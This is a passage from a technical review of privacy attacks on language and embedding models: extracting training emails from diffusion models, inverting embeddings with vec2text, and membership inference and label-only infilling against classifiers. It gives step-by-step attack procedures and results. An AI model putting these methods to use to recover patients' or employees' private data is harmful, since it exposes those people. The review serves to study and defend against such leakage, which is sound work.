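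They also suggest that no method can exceed the exact extraction possible when a model writes one token at a time from left to right, as a decoder does. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it compares the number of steps, not the order in which tokens are filled in. With 45% of tokens hidden, BERT restored 37.5% of them when it first filled the positions it was most confident about, and 34.4% when it went from left to right.

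### With only the beginning of the text

Luo and colleagues then compared extraction of personal data from a decoder and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters and trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer and set-up. Both then trained for one pass on emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers gave each model the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers in those emails. The table shows how many of these items an attacker has at least an even chance of extracting within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion models fill in one token per step.

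| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion model, 1.1 billion parameters | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 179 | 23 |

Filling the whole gap in one step, LLaDA gave up only 9 addresses.

This pair is much better matched than T5 and GPT-Neo, because the two models have the same training text and size. The decoder leaked thirteen times as many addresses. But the models still differ in both network and objective, and the test suits the decoder, which was trained only to continue text from the left. The diffusion model was trained to use the text on both sides of a gap, but the test gave it only one side. Luo and colleagues think the match between the decoder's training and the test may explain part of the difference.

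### The attacker with a redacted copy

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) gave the diffusion models the text on both sides of each blank. They assume an attacker who has a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered its release or part of it leaked. A hospital could create the same situation by publishing de-identified notes for research along with a model trained on the originals.

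Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, had already defined this attacker and tried the attack on GPT-2. Diffusion models make it simpler, because filling gaps is what they do. An invented redacted email might read:

"Maria, the tenant signed on Tuesday. Please send the inventory to ____ before Friday. Jan Claes will meet you at the door."

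The missing text is "jan.claes@hotmail.com", which a tokenizer might split into eight tokens: jan, ., cla, es, @, hotmail, ., com. The attacker replaces the black bar with eight masks and has the model fill them in one at a time, starting with the one it is most confident about. The model might begin with "@", the last full stop and "com", because the sentence needs an email address. The name after the gap then suggests "jan", the other full stop, "cla" and "es". Nothing in the message suggests "hotmail", so the model must either guess a common provider or have memorized this one.

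A decoder writes from left to right, so it can't use a name that comes after the gap. But the attacker can have the decoder write 16 guesses from the words before the gap, paste each one into the full message, and keep the guess that makes the whole message most probable under the model. Lukas and colleagues devised this method and found that it could recover up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks.

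Wang and Asokan trained the diffusion models LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B and the decoder Llama 2 7B for five passes on 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows the share of email addresses that each model reproduced exactly.

| What the attacker uses | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the gap, one guess | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Text on both sides, best of 16 guesses | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
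| Text on both sides, filling the gap directly | not applicable | 40.5% | 10.8% |

Given only a prefix, the decoder leaked the most addresses, as in Luo and colleagues' test. Given the redacted copy, LLaDA leaked two and a half times as many addresses as it had from a prefix, and more than the decoder had from a prefix. The decoder still leaked more than LLaDA, at 49.9%, when it could also use the text after the gap. Direct filling also recovered 28.9% of phone numbers from LLaDA and 35.8% from Dream.

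The position of the visible text mattered in other tests. Given 50 tokens of a 100-token email passage, LLaDA revealed 6.33% of the addresses if those tokens were split between the two ends, but 1.95% if they all came first. These figures are lower than in the table because the model had to write 50 tokens in a row, and the address could be far from the visible text. Whole passages were much harder to extract. On a mixture of web text, books and other sources, LLaDA exactly reproduced 0.41% of passages when given both ends and 0.18% when given the beginning.

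Wang and Asokan also trained diffusion models on pairs of user questions and responses. Given a response, LLaDA recovered the exact question 3.36% of the time. Someone who obtained a reply to a patient's question might be able to recover the question.

### How much of the 40.5% is memory?

LLaDA filled in 1.4% of the redacted addresses correctly before training on the emails and 40.5% afterward. Wang and Asokan take this rise as confirmation that the model was recalling training text. That is probably true of much of the rise, but training on Enron emails also teaches a model the company's address format. If most employees' addresses combine their first and last names in the same way, a model can use a name in the surrounding text to work out an address that wasn't in its training data.

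Testing the model on emails it did not train on would separate memorization from inference. Wang and Asokan did this for the tests with 50 visible tokens, where LLaDA revealed at most 0.12% of addresses from new emails, compared with 1.95% to 6.33% from training emails. They report no such control for the attack on fully redacted copies, where the model has the most context to infer from. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization, because a name doesn't determine a phone number. LLaDA's score for those rose from 0.3% to 28.9%. But an employee's number may appear in many emails, which would make it easier to memorize than a detail mentioned once.

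Outside knowledge can similarly inflate the results. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used language models to help identify people in redacted Wikipedia articles and court rulings, and warns that the models may have seen the originals online. LLaDA's 1.4% result before training suggests that outside knowledge had little effect on the results for the Enron addresses.

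The attacker also needs to know how long the gap is. In Wang and Asokan's test, the masks cover exactly the tokens of the missing address. A black redaction bar shows only the rough length, and a label such as "email address" doesn't show it at all, so a real attacker would have to try several lengths and choose among the answers. But an attacker can also use near misses by trying variations on them, and LLaDA got 47.3% of addresses right to within two tokens.

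Wang and Asokan made five training passes over 10,000 emails with LLaDA and Dream, because nobody outside the developers knows what the models originally trained on. The results therefore measure what the models memorized from the emails, not from the web. The set-up is closer to a hospital training a public model repeatedly on its own notes.

After Wang and Asokan further trained the Enron version of LLaDA on general instructions, it revealed fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before. A chatbot made from a hospital's encoder might therefore retain some of what the encoder memorized. Using fewer steps, or smaller blocks of text filled from left to right, also reduced extraction, but this helps only an operator who keeps the weights private.

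### Why did the attacks on BERT fail?

BERT and LLaDA share an objective and much of their network, yet researchers recovered hardly any reliable links between patients and diagnoses from clinical BERT. Membership inference gives no sign that BERT memorized less. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) tried to tell which texts LLaDA and Dream had been fine-tuned on. Their attack had an AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream when it used the model from before fine-tuning as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 when it didn't. The attack on clinical BERT by Mireshghallah and colleagues had an AUC of 0.900 with a reference model and 0.662 without one. The data and the non-members differ, so the similar numbers may be partly luck, but a reference model makes the attack much more accurate on both kinds of model.

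The studies differ most clearly in what the attackers had. Lehman and colleagues gave BERT short hand-written sentences or no text at all, while Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA the rest of the training passage, which more than doubled the leakage. Nakamura and colleagues' best-informed attacker also had redacted notes, but used BERT to write new documents instead of filling the gaps in the notes.

Dentan and colleagues' results suggest that, given the right context, an attacker can extract some training data from a small encoder. In one comparison, they attacked an ordinary BERT trained to label receipts, and their reconstructions were on average about 15% closer to the hidden fields than guesses based on public information. This is a weak leak from a model trained on a few hundred documents for many passes.

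The other differences are untested. LLaDA is about 70 times the size of the smaller BERT, and among decoders larger models memorize more. It also trained with anywhere from none to all of its tokens hidden, which may have taught it to recall a long string from a few clues. The secrets differed too, since an email address is a distinctive string that may appear in dozens of messages, while a diagnosis such as pneumonia is a common word that fits thousands of patients. Names are more distinctive than diagnoses, but full names were rare in the clinical notes. Clinical BERT made many more training passes than LLaDA, so the number of passes can't explain BERT's resistance to extraction.

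A researcher could test this directly with Lehman and colleagues' models by hiding the invented names in full notes and checking whether BERT restored them more accurately for patients in its training data than for other patients. If it did, the earlier attacks failed mainly because they queried the model in the wrong way. If it didn't, BERT's size or masking rate would be the more likely reason they failed, and the next step would be to test a larger encoder.

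## What do embedding models give away about their training data?

Most of the attacks on clinical BERT relied on the probabilities it gives to words, but an embedding model returns only a vector for the whole text. A hospital might share the vectors of its notes, the model that produced them, or both. The vectors can expose the notes they were computed from, whether or not the model trained on them, while the weights can expose training texts even if nobody shares a vector. The best-known results concern the vectors and are easy to mistake for evidence about the weights. An attack that would work just as well on a note written after training isn't evidence of what the model reveals about its training data.

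### From a vector back to the text

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a small network to list the words of a sentence from its vector. Across several models, it recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words, though not their order. Even without their order, words such as "Peeters", "HIV" and "pneumonia" can together reveal private medical information.

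Three years later, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) recovered whole sentences from their embeddings with a method called vec2text. The attacker needs the embedding and the ability to send texts to the model that produced it.

1. Send millions of public texts to the embedding model and store each text with its vector. Five million passages of 70 tokens cost $35 at 2023 prices.
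2. Train a text generator on these pairs to write a text when given its vector.
3. Give the generator the stolen vector and take its first guess.
4. Send the guess to the embedding model and compare the new vector with the stolen one.
5. Give a second generator the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and have it write a correction. Repeat, keeping a correction only if its vector is closer to the target.

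For Maria's line, the first guess might be "Maria Peters was admitted with HIV and a lung infection". Its vector would be close to the stolen one, and the remaining difference helps the second generator correct the surname and the word "pneumonia". The attacker can stop when the vectors match, because two different texts almost never have the same vector.

On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92.0%.

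| Attack | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26.0% |

The clinical notes came from MIMIC-III, with invented names inserted by Lehman and colleagues, and were cut to 32 tokens. The attack recovered only a quarter of the notes word for word, but it recovered the patient's full name from 89.2% of all the notes, compared with 10.8% without the correction steps. It did worst on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic". It also got some names slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson", but a patient could still be identified from a name that close.

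Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text against two of them and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring capitalization when counting exact matches. On health-related chatbot prompts, it recovered 47.4% exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. On general prompts, the figures were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health prompts may have been easier because many of them follow set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The attack used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate, so a more thorough search would probably recover more.

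Other recent work has reduced what the attacker needs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to search for a text whose vector matches the target, so the attacker no longer has to train a generator for each embedding model. This method recovers the meaning more reliably than the exact words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reports that a newer method, Zero2Text, also needs no training and no leaked texts, only the vector and access to the model. Hiding the model's name may not protect it, because Raelijohn and colleagues identified which of several known embedding models a search system used from only the documents it returned.

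An attacker who cannot query the model does worse. Raelijohn and colleagues report that one method for this case, which learns a substitute model from a small set of leaked texts and vectors, reached an overlap score of only 0.22 out of 1 against an OpenAI model.

### Noise, length and what a hospital can share

The usual defence is to add a little random noise to every vector. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered search quality by about 2% and cut their attack's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. The noise especially disrupts the correction steps. It moves a vector of 768 numbers by about 0.28, which is a large shift for a vector of length 1. If the service adds noise to every answer, the vector of the attacker's guess is noisy too, and the difference between the two vectors contains noise of about 0.39. Once the guess is nearly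 right, the second generator is mostly correcting for noise.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) overcomes much of this protection by training a network to remove the noise before the attack. The attacker needs only noisy vectors and an estimate of the noise's strength, which anyone can get by sending the same text ten times. On noisy vectors, the recovered text scored about 154% higher than vec2text's on a standard measure of overlap with the original. That increase is from a low baseline, so the noise still hides a good deal, but testing a defence only against vec2text overstates its strength.

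Length gives more protection, at least against exact recovery. An attacker is unlikely to recover a full discharge summary word for word from a single vector. But search systems usually split long documents into short passages and store a vector for each, and short passages are the easiest to invert. Even on biomedical passages of about 127 tokens, vec2text scored 59.5 out of 100 for getting the right words. Sharing a vector for every token, as some research projects do with a model's internal layers, is riskier still. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports an attack that perfectly recovered every 20-token prompt from such vectors, taken from one layer of a small GPT-2.

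A hospital that stores its notes as vectors with an outside company should therefore protect the vectors as it protects the notes, as Morris and colleagues recommend. Removing names before computing the vectors is a stronger safeguard than adding noise afterwards, because no attack can recover a name that was never in the input. This holds whatever data the embedding model trained on. GTR-base is a public model that had presumably never trained on the clinical notes, yet the attack still recovered names from its vectors.

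### Word vectors trained on health records

The simplest embedding model is a table with one fixed vector for each word. Methods such as Word2Vec build the table by moving the vectors of words that occur near each other closer together. The table reveals some of its training data even without an attack because, as Song and Raghunathan point out, every word in it must have been in that data. For example, if de-identification software missed an unusual surname, the table will include that surname.

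Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, trained three kinds of word vectors on about 400,000 doctors' consultation notes after removing personal details. They could reconstruct up to about two-thirds of the full names that the removal had missed from the vectors. The vectors also linked names to conditions, because the distance between a patient's name and a billing code for a diagnosis differed depending on whether the patient had received that code. Lehman and colleagues later found a weaker link between names and conditions in word vectors trained on notes with a name at the start of every sentence, but found none in BERT.

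These old models may leak more directly than BERT because each name has its own vector, which the training text alone determines. BERT splits an unusual surname into common pieces and shares its weights across all words. Another of Song and Raghunathan's results would fit this explanation. They trained three kinds of word vectors on half of a set of about 150,000 Wikipedia articles, then tried to tell five-word passages in that half from passages in the other half, using only how close the words' vectors were. The attack's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) was under 10 points for passages around common words and about 30 for passages around rare words. The attack worked least well on FastText, which builds its vectors from pieces of words.

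### Membership in the training data of an encoder

Most modern embedding models, which process whole texts or images, learn by contrastive training, which gives related inputs similar vectors. Song and Raghunathan trained two such models on 40 million sentences from half of a collection of 14,000 books. Neighbouring sentences from the training books should have more similar vectors than those from the other books. An attacker using a single pair of sentences had an advantage below 10 points. Combining all the sentences of a book, and using known training examples to learn which directions in the vectors matter most, raised the advantage to 30 points for books with rare words. A patient's file, like a book, contains many passages by which an attacker could recognize it.

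Later research on images found much stronger signals. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, attacked image encoders using only the length of each vector:

length = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

In one of the encoders tested, training images had consistently shorter vectors than new images. To use this difference, an attacker must be able to query the encoder and know some of its training images. The attacker fits one bell curve to the vector lengths of those known images and another to the lengths for images from outside the training data, which can be random pixels. The attacker then classifies any other image as training data if its vector length fits the first curve better.

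Sun and colleagues trained the same network on 20,000 images with three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method. Members (images used in training) and non-members came from the same collections, which makes the test fairer than many.

| Training method | Accuracy of the length attack | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| MoCo-v2 | 72–77% | 0.3–0.4% |
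| MoCo-v3 | 91–98% | 0.8–3.3% |

Changing only the training method raised the attack's performance from chance to nearly perfect. Changing the network had a less consistent effect. With MoCo-v3 training, a Transformer leaked slightly more than a convolutional network to one attack and much less to another.

The reassuring figures in the last column are probably not real measurements. In the detailed results on one image collection, the rate is always 0.1% multiplied by the attack's overall ratio of true to false positives. For example, an attack with a precision of 0.770 has a ratio of 0.770/0.230, or 3.35, and its reported rate is 0.336%. This calculation assumes that the attack's most confident guesses are no better than its average ones, but the measure is supposed to test whether they are. If the researchers calculated the length attack's figures in the same way, its best result corresponds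 to flagging about 99% of members and 3% of non-members. At those rates, if one candidate in ten were a member, about 78% of the candidates it flagged would be members.

These numbers may not apply directly to a hospital's text model, because the encoders trained for 2,000 passes over a small dataset, far more than usual, and Sun and colleagues tested no text. A service can block this attack by scaling every vector to a length of 1, which many embedding models do by default. That would not stop someone who has the weights and can read the vectors before the scaling.

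### Heart recordings, tested patient by patient

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, studied a setting closer to medical practice. They trained encoders on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five public datasets, one at a time. Some encoders learned contrastively and others by restoring hidden parts of the signal, as BERT restores hidden words. The attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's recordings were in the training data.

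The researchers tested attacks with several kinds of access. In one, the attacker receives vectors, averages those from a person's ten-second segments, and measures how close that average is to the averages for people known to be in the training data. In another, the attacker sees only a score, such as a masked model's error in restoring the signal. The table gives the AUC for one contrastive encoder (SimCLR) and one masked encoder (MAE-CNN).

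| Training dataset | Contrastive encoder, from vectors | Masked encoder, from vectors | Masked encoder, from its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB, long wearable recordings | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.944 |
| CHFDB, heart failure patients | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| LTDB, day-long recordings | 0.750 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| MITDB, irregular heartbeats | 0.680 | 0.550 | 0.563 |
| SHAREE, patients with high blood pressure | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.490 |

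The attack scored a perfect 1.000 on two groups of patients, but the non-members came from the other datasets, which used different equipment, sampled the signal at rates from 128 to 1,000 times a second, and covered different illnesses. An encoder that had never trained on any of these patients might still place recordings from the same dataset close together, so the attack could succeed without detecting memorization. Running the attack on such an encoder would show how much of the score comes from differences between datasets. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect the dataset and not the person. They argue that a patient can still be harmed if an attacker learns which hospital's data a model used, which is true if the hospital is a specialist clinic.

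The tests also involved very few people. In the two groups with perfect scores, the shares of members caught are multiples of one seventh, which suggests about seven members in each test. Perfectly separating seven patients is weak evidence about a hospital with thousands, and a test that small can't measure a false positive rate of 1%, which the researchers used to set their threshold. On SHAREE, where the same calculation suggests 69 members, the vector attack on the contrastive encoder caught 26%.

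Comparing the columns is somewhat more useful, since every attack had the same problem with non-members. The contrastive encoder leaked most through its vectors, while on BUTQDB the masked encoder leaked much more through its error. An operator who withholds the vectors but returns a "signal quality" score based on that error may be withholding the safer output.

### Guessing the object from the background

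Membership attacks show whether an encoder was trained on a record, but not what the record contains. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan et al., 2023) tests whether an image encoder has memorized content that the attacker cannot see, and includes the control that the ECG study lacks.

1. Split a collection of labelled photographs into two sets, and train one encoder on each.
2. Take a training photograph of, say, a black swan on a lake, and cut out a corner that shows only water.
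3. Compute the corner's vector with the encoder that trained on this photograph, and find the public images with the most similar vectors.
4. Guess that the hidden object is whatever appears most often in those images.
5. Repeat with the encoder that trained on the other set.

Both encoders may guess "duck", since ducks are often on water. If only the encoder that trained on the photograph reliably guesses "black swan", it has memorized the link between this stretch of water and this bird. Meehan and colleagues call this déjà vu memorization. They found it in several kinds of encoder, and the usual tests of encoder quality did not detect it. They could sometimes produce a picture of the hidden object by using a separate generator that draws an image from a vector.

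The generator fills in details from other images, so the picture is not a copy of the training photograph. But the attacker learns a fact that was missing from the part they held, using only vectors. Similarly, someone with a harmless part of a patient's record might learn the diagnosis contained in the rest.

### The nearest test on text

Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, tried something similar with sentences. They took Wikipedia sentences on which two text embedding models had trained, and had a language model write two versions of each. One version replaced the names with placeholders. The other used different, plausible names, so that a sentence about the German general Rommel became one about "General von Kluge". They computed the vector of the placeholder version and gave it to a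 GPT-2 decoder trained on unrelated chat conversations. Then they compared the probabilities the decoder assigned to the original names and to the substitutes.

Without the vector, the decoder assigned about equal probability to the original names and the alternatives. With it, the original names were clearly more probable, by a factor of roughly 19 per token for one of the models (about 2.9 on a logarithmic scale). Tragoudaras and colleagues concluded that the vectors carry sensitive information from the training data.

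Their evidence doesn't establish that. They didn't test sentences the embedding models had never trained on, so the advantage might be the same for any sentence. The version with placeholders also kept part of the original description, of a commander who often moved up close to the front during a campaign. The vector for that remaining text may fit the original names better than invented ones even if the model hasn't memorized the sentence. Most of the gap also came from the substitutes, whose average log-probability fell from −11.26 to −13.33, while that of the original names rose only from −11.05 to −10.40.

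The attack also falls far short of extraction. A log-probability of −10.40 is about 1 in 33,000 for each token, so the decoder would almost never write the right name on its own. Repeating the test with a second embedding model trained on different sentences, as Meehan and colleagues did for images, would show whether there is any memorization.

### Decoders that output vectors

These tests involved fairly small encoders. Many current text embedding models are large decoders that their developers have adapted to return vectors. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

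- PromptEOL leaves the model alone. It asks the decoder to sum up a sentence in one word and reads the internal vector at the point where the answer would begin.
- E5-Mistral retrains the decoder contrastively on synthetic pairs of texts.
- LLM2Vec changes the network so that each token can draw on text to its right as well as its left, then adds a short round of training.

So an embedding model can have a decoder's structure and original training objective but return only vectors. If the developer used the first method and released the weights, the release contains the original decoder. Anyone who downloads it can run it as a text generator and extract whatever training data was extractable before.

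Nobody appears to have tested whether the original training text can still be extracted from retrained decoders. The nearest evidence is from models that write computer code. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that after further training on new code, an attacker could extract considerably less of the original training code, but still some, and longer prompts still extracted more. Those models were still being trained to predict the next token. Contrastive training doesn't involve that task, so it may more quickly damage a model's ability to write while leaving much of what it memorized in place. Diera and colleagues' email classifier seems to have suffered that kind of damage.

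An attacker might restore an embedding model's missing word-predicting layer. E5-Mistral's developers started from Mistral, a public decoder, so anyone can download the original layer and put it back. The attacker can also compare the two models' weights to learn about the data used to train E5-Mistral from Mistral. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) does this for language models that write text, but its method is designed to find data that would be as useful for training as the real data, not the actual records.

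Which training data is at risk depends on how the developer built the model. If a hospital adapts a public decoder by contrastive training on its notes, it never trains the model to predict their text, and an attacker would have to find traces of the notes in the model's embeddings. If the hospital first trains the decoder to predict its notes and then turns it into an embedding model, the first stage is ordinary decoder training and leads to the same memorization. The hospital would then be relying on the second stage to erase or hide what the model memorized in the first.

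Nobody appears to have recovered verbatim training text from the weights of any embedding model. The closest results are the names left in Abdalla's word vectors and the hidden objects in Meehan's photographs. For embedding models built from decoders, though, the lack of a successful attack is very weak evidence that extraction is impossible, because nobody seems to have made a serious attempt.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether memorized names survive a decoder's conversion into an embedding model. A researcher could train a small decoder on notes with invented names, measure how many names can be extracted, and then retrain it contrastively on other text. The researcher would then put the original prediction layer back, train that layer briefly on public text so that it fits, and measure again. Names extracted from this model, but not from a decoder never trained on the notes,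 would have survived the conversion.

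## What can be recovered from a classifier that outputs only labels?

A classifier seems like the safest model to share because it returns so little. A model that sorts clinical notes into 100 diagnosis codes returns at most 100 probabilities per note, and often only the top code, so it can't output a sentence about a patient such as Maria Peeters.

A downloaded classifier contains much more than the layer that produces its labels. If a hospital built a classifier with 100 codes from the smaller BERT, that layer has about 77,000 parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. The rest is the encoder, which is usually retrained on the hospital's notes. Diera and colleagues recovered almost nothing by putting BERT's word-predicting layer back on such models. Several other attacks work from the labels instead, including one by Dentan and colleagues on form-reading models.

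### Finding a missing word from the label

*Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (Elmahdy, Inan and Sim, 2022) describes the simplest of these attacks. The attacker has most of a training text, knows its label, and can see the probability the model gives to that label. Training raised that probability for the complete text, so filling in the correct missing word may raise it too.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to send notes to the correct ward. An attacker knows that Maria's note went to infectious diseases and that it contains the line "Maria Peeters has ____ and was admitted with pneumonia," but doesn't know what fills the blank.

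1. Put a word from the model's vocabulary in the gap.
2. Send the line to the classifier and record the probability of "infectious diseases".
3. Repeat for every other word in the vocabulary.
4. Keep the words that gave the highest probabilities.
5. If a second word is missing, repeat the search with each of the kept words in place.

In symbols, the best guess is the word v that maximizes P(label | text with v in the gap).

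"HIV" would score well here for any patient, because HIV is associated with that ward. "Tuberculosis" might too. A high score can come from what the classifier was meant to learn, and with real notes it is hard to tell that learning apart from memorization.

Elmahdy and colleagues avoided the problem by planting a meaningless secret, called a canary. They trained BERT to sort 10,000 Reddit posts into 100 forums, and added up to 100 copies of a string of ten random words, such as "expected Disney activated Fulton rebel scalp Stark fraud myths Palestine", to the smallest forum. At first the attack mostly failed. The model already predicted the forum with high confidence after seven to nine words, so every candidate for the last word scored about the same. The researchers then gave each of the other forums one string with the same opening and a different ending, so that only the ending identified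 the forum.

| Copies of the string in the training data | Runs in which the top 100 guesses included the last word |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 5 of 10 |
| 25 | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 |

A random shortlist of 100 words from the 17,000 candidates would include the right one 0.6% of the time, so the model had clearly memorized something. But the attacker still had to choose among 100 words. With 100 copies and two words missing, the attack succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and with three missing it never succeeded.

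The strings with shared openings resemble real hospital notes written from a template, which also begin alike and differ in one field. A hundred copies of one record would be unusual, though. On the other hand, this model had hardly overfitted (it classified 48% of training posts and 43% of new ones correctly), and a hospital whose model overfits more might leak more.

### Searching with the weights

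An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to try words one at a time. Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, attacked a model of the kind voice assistants use, which identifies the purpose of a request and marks the names and numbers in it. It was a bi-LSTM, an older design than BERT. They planted requests such as "my pin code is" followed by random digits in the training data, and assumed the attacker knows the opening words and the labels.

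The attack freezes the model's weights and solves for the missing words. Each missing word starts as a blend of the vectors of all the candidate words. The attack adjusts the blend to lower the model's error on the known labels, and gradually narrows it to one word. Parikh and colleagues limited the candidates to ten digits, or to twelve colours in a second test, which makes the search far easier than one over a whole vocabulary.

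With 500 copies in the training data, the attack recovered 4 of 10 four-digit codes exactly, and its reported success rate in the best configuration was about half. Guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With a single copy, the attack recovered about a tenth of the codes, and it found the last seven digits of a phone number at the same rate when the attacker knew the area code. The trials were too few for a tenth to be a good estimate of the true rate, but luck is unlikely to explain the results.

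Parikh and colleagues weren't sure why the attack worked. They thought memorization likely, yet it did best on a dataset that should have been harder to memorize than a smaller one they also tried, and it got worse beyond 1,000 copies. Three ordinary training practices reduced it to about chance in combination, with no significant loss of accuracy:

- switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout)
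- stopping training early
- giving the model the spelling of each word as an extra input

Dropout and early stopping should reduce memorization. The spelling input mainly makes the attacker's search harder, so the secret may remain in the weights, where a better attack could find it.

### Fluent text from a classifier

*Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) describes an attempt to recover whole sentences from BERT classifiers. The attacker has the classifier's weights and public text of the same kind as the private training data. They train GPT-2 on the public text and prompt it with common phrases. As GPT-2 writes, the attack repeatedly adjusts GPT-2's internal state to make the classifier more confident in a chosen label, such as "five stars".

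In the reported experiments, the attack recovered 67.8% of the private data from a classifier of emotions and 84.3% from a classifier of Yelp reviews. These figures count individual words, not sentences, and leave out common words such as "the". A word from anywhere in the private data can count as recovered, and restaurant reviews share most of their vocabulary.

| What wrote the text | Emotion data, words recovered | Yelp data, words recovered |
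|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 steered by the BERT classifier | 67.8% | 84.3% |

Access to the classifier therefore added 8 to 11 points, but that gain may not reflect memorization. Steering GPT-2 towards five-star reviews should produce more of the words common in five-star reviews, whichever reviews the classifier was trained on. Even the closest matches are loose. For a private review that praised the atmosphere at a restaurant called the Parlor, the attack produced "The Parlor has soo, the best Mexican restaurants in Phoenix Palace!" Other reviews of the Parlor were probably in the public data, because the team had split one set of reviews at random into public and private parts.

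### Who was in the training data?

The same experiment contains better evidence of a leak. The Yelp classifier gave the right star rating to 95% of the reviews it had trained on and 64% of the others. An attacker who calls a review a member of the training set whenever the classifier rates it correctly would therefore flag members 31 percentage points more often than non-members. The attack is crude, since only 60% of the flagged reviews would be members if half the candidates were. But it needs only the label, so hiding the probabilities wouldn't stop it.

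Classifiers that overfit less leak less about their training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT and a logistic regression model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Logistic regression is a much simpler method, which here uses weighted counts of words and word pairs. A loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.580 against DistilBERT and 0.562 against logistic regression. Training DistilBERT for two passes instead of three lowered the AUC to 0.565 and left the model's accuracy at 94.7%.

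Even these modest figures are probably too high, because members and non-members came from different files. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.05 on its training sentences, 0.23 on unused sentences from the same file, and 0.45 on the file that supplied the non-members. The model had trained on neither of the last two sets, so the difference between them, which is over half of the gap that the attack exploits, does not come from membership.

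### Membership in the encoder's older training data

A hospital might train an encoder on a large archive of notes, then use a smaller labelled set to turn it into a classifier. In *Inside the Black Box*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier built this way still reveals the data used to train its encoder.

One study retrained BERT and three similar encoders, all originally trained partly on Wikipedia and a collection of books, for five tasks. The attacker sees only the retrained model's outputs but has some texts known to be in the original training data, and trains a small network to distinguish the outputs for those texts from the outputs for other texts. When half of the tested texts were in BERT's original training data, about 77% of the texts the network flagged were in that data for the classification tasks, and about 87% for the other two tasks.

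The non-members in that test included film reviews and example sentences from linguistics, which are easy to tell apart from encyclopedia text. For a stricter test, Xin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the training passages and used the paraphrases as non-members.

| Task of the finished model | Attack accuracy across the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 55–60% |
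| Topic of a news story | 58–82% |
| Star rating of a review | 59–80% |
| Marking names in text | 73–88% |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 83–94% |

The attack did little better against the model with two labels than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. It did best against models that return an output for every word. The Antwerp model works this way, although its older training data was general Dutch text, not patient records.

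Some of the attack's accuracy may still come from style. Several of the training passages printed in the paper have no punctuation, while their paraphrases do, and a model that labels every word could easily react to that. Like the attack on heart recordings, this one needs a control encoder that never trained on the members. If most of the accuracy does come from membership, retraining an encoder on labels doesn't erase what it learned earlier. More retraining weakened the attack, but it still worked.

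### Details that the task never asks for

The Reddit test is evidence that a model can memorize details it never has to output, since the model there only had to name a forum. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, looked for the same effect with real patient records. They worked with decoders, mainly a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, so their results don't transfer directly to an encoder with a labelling layer.

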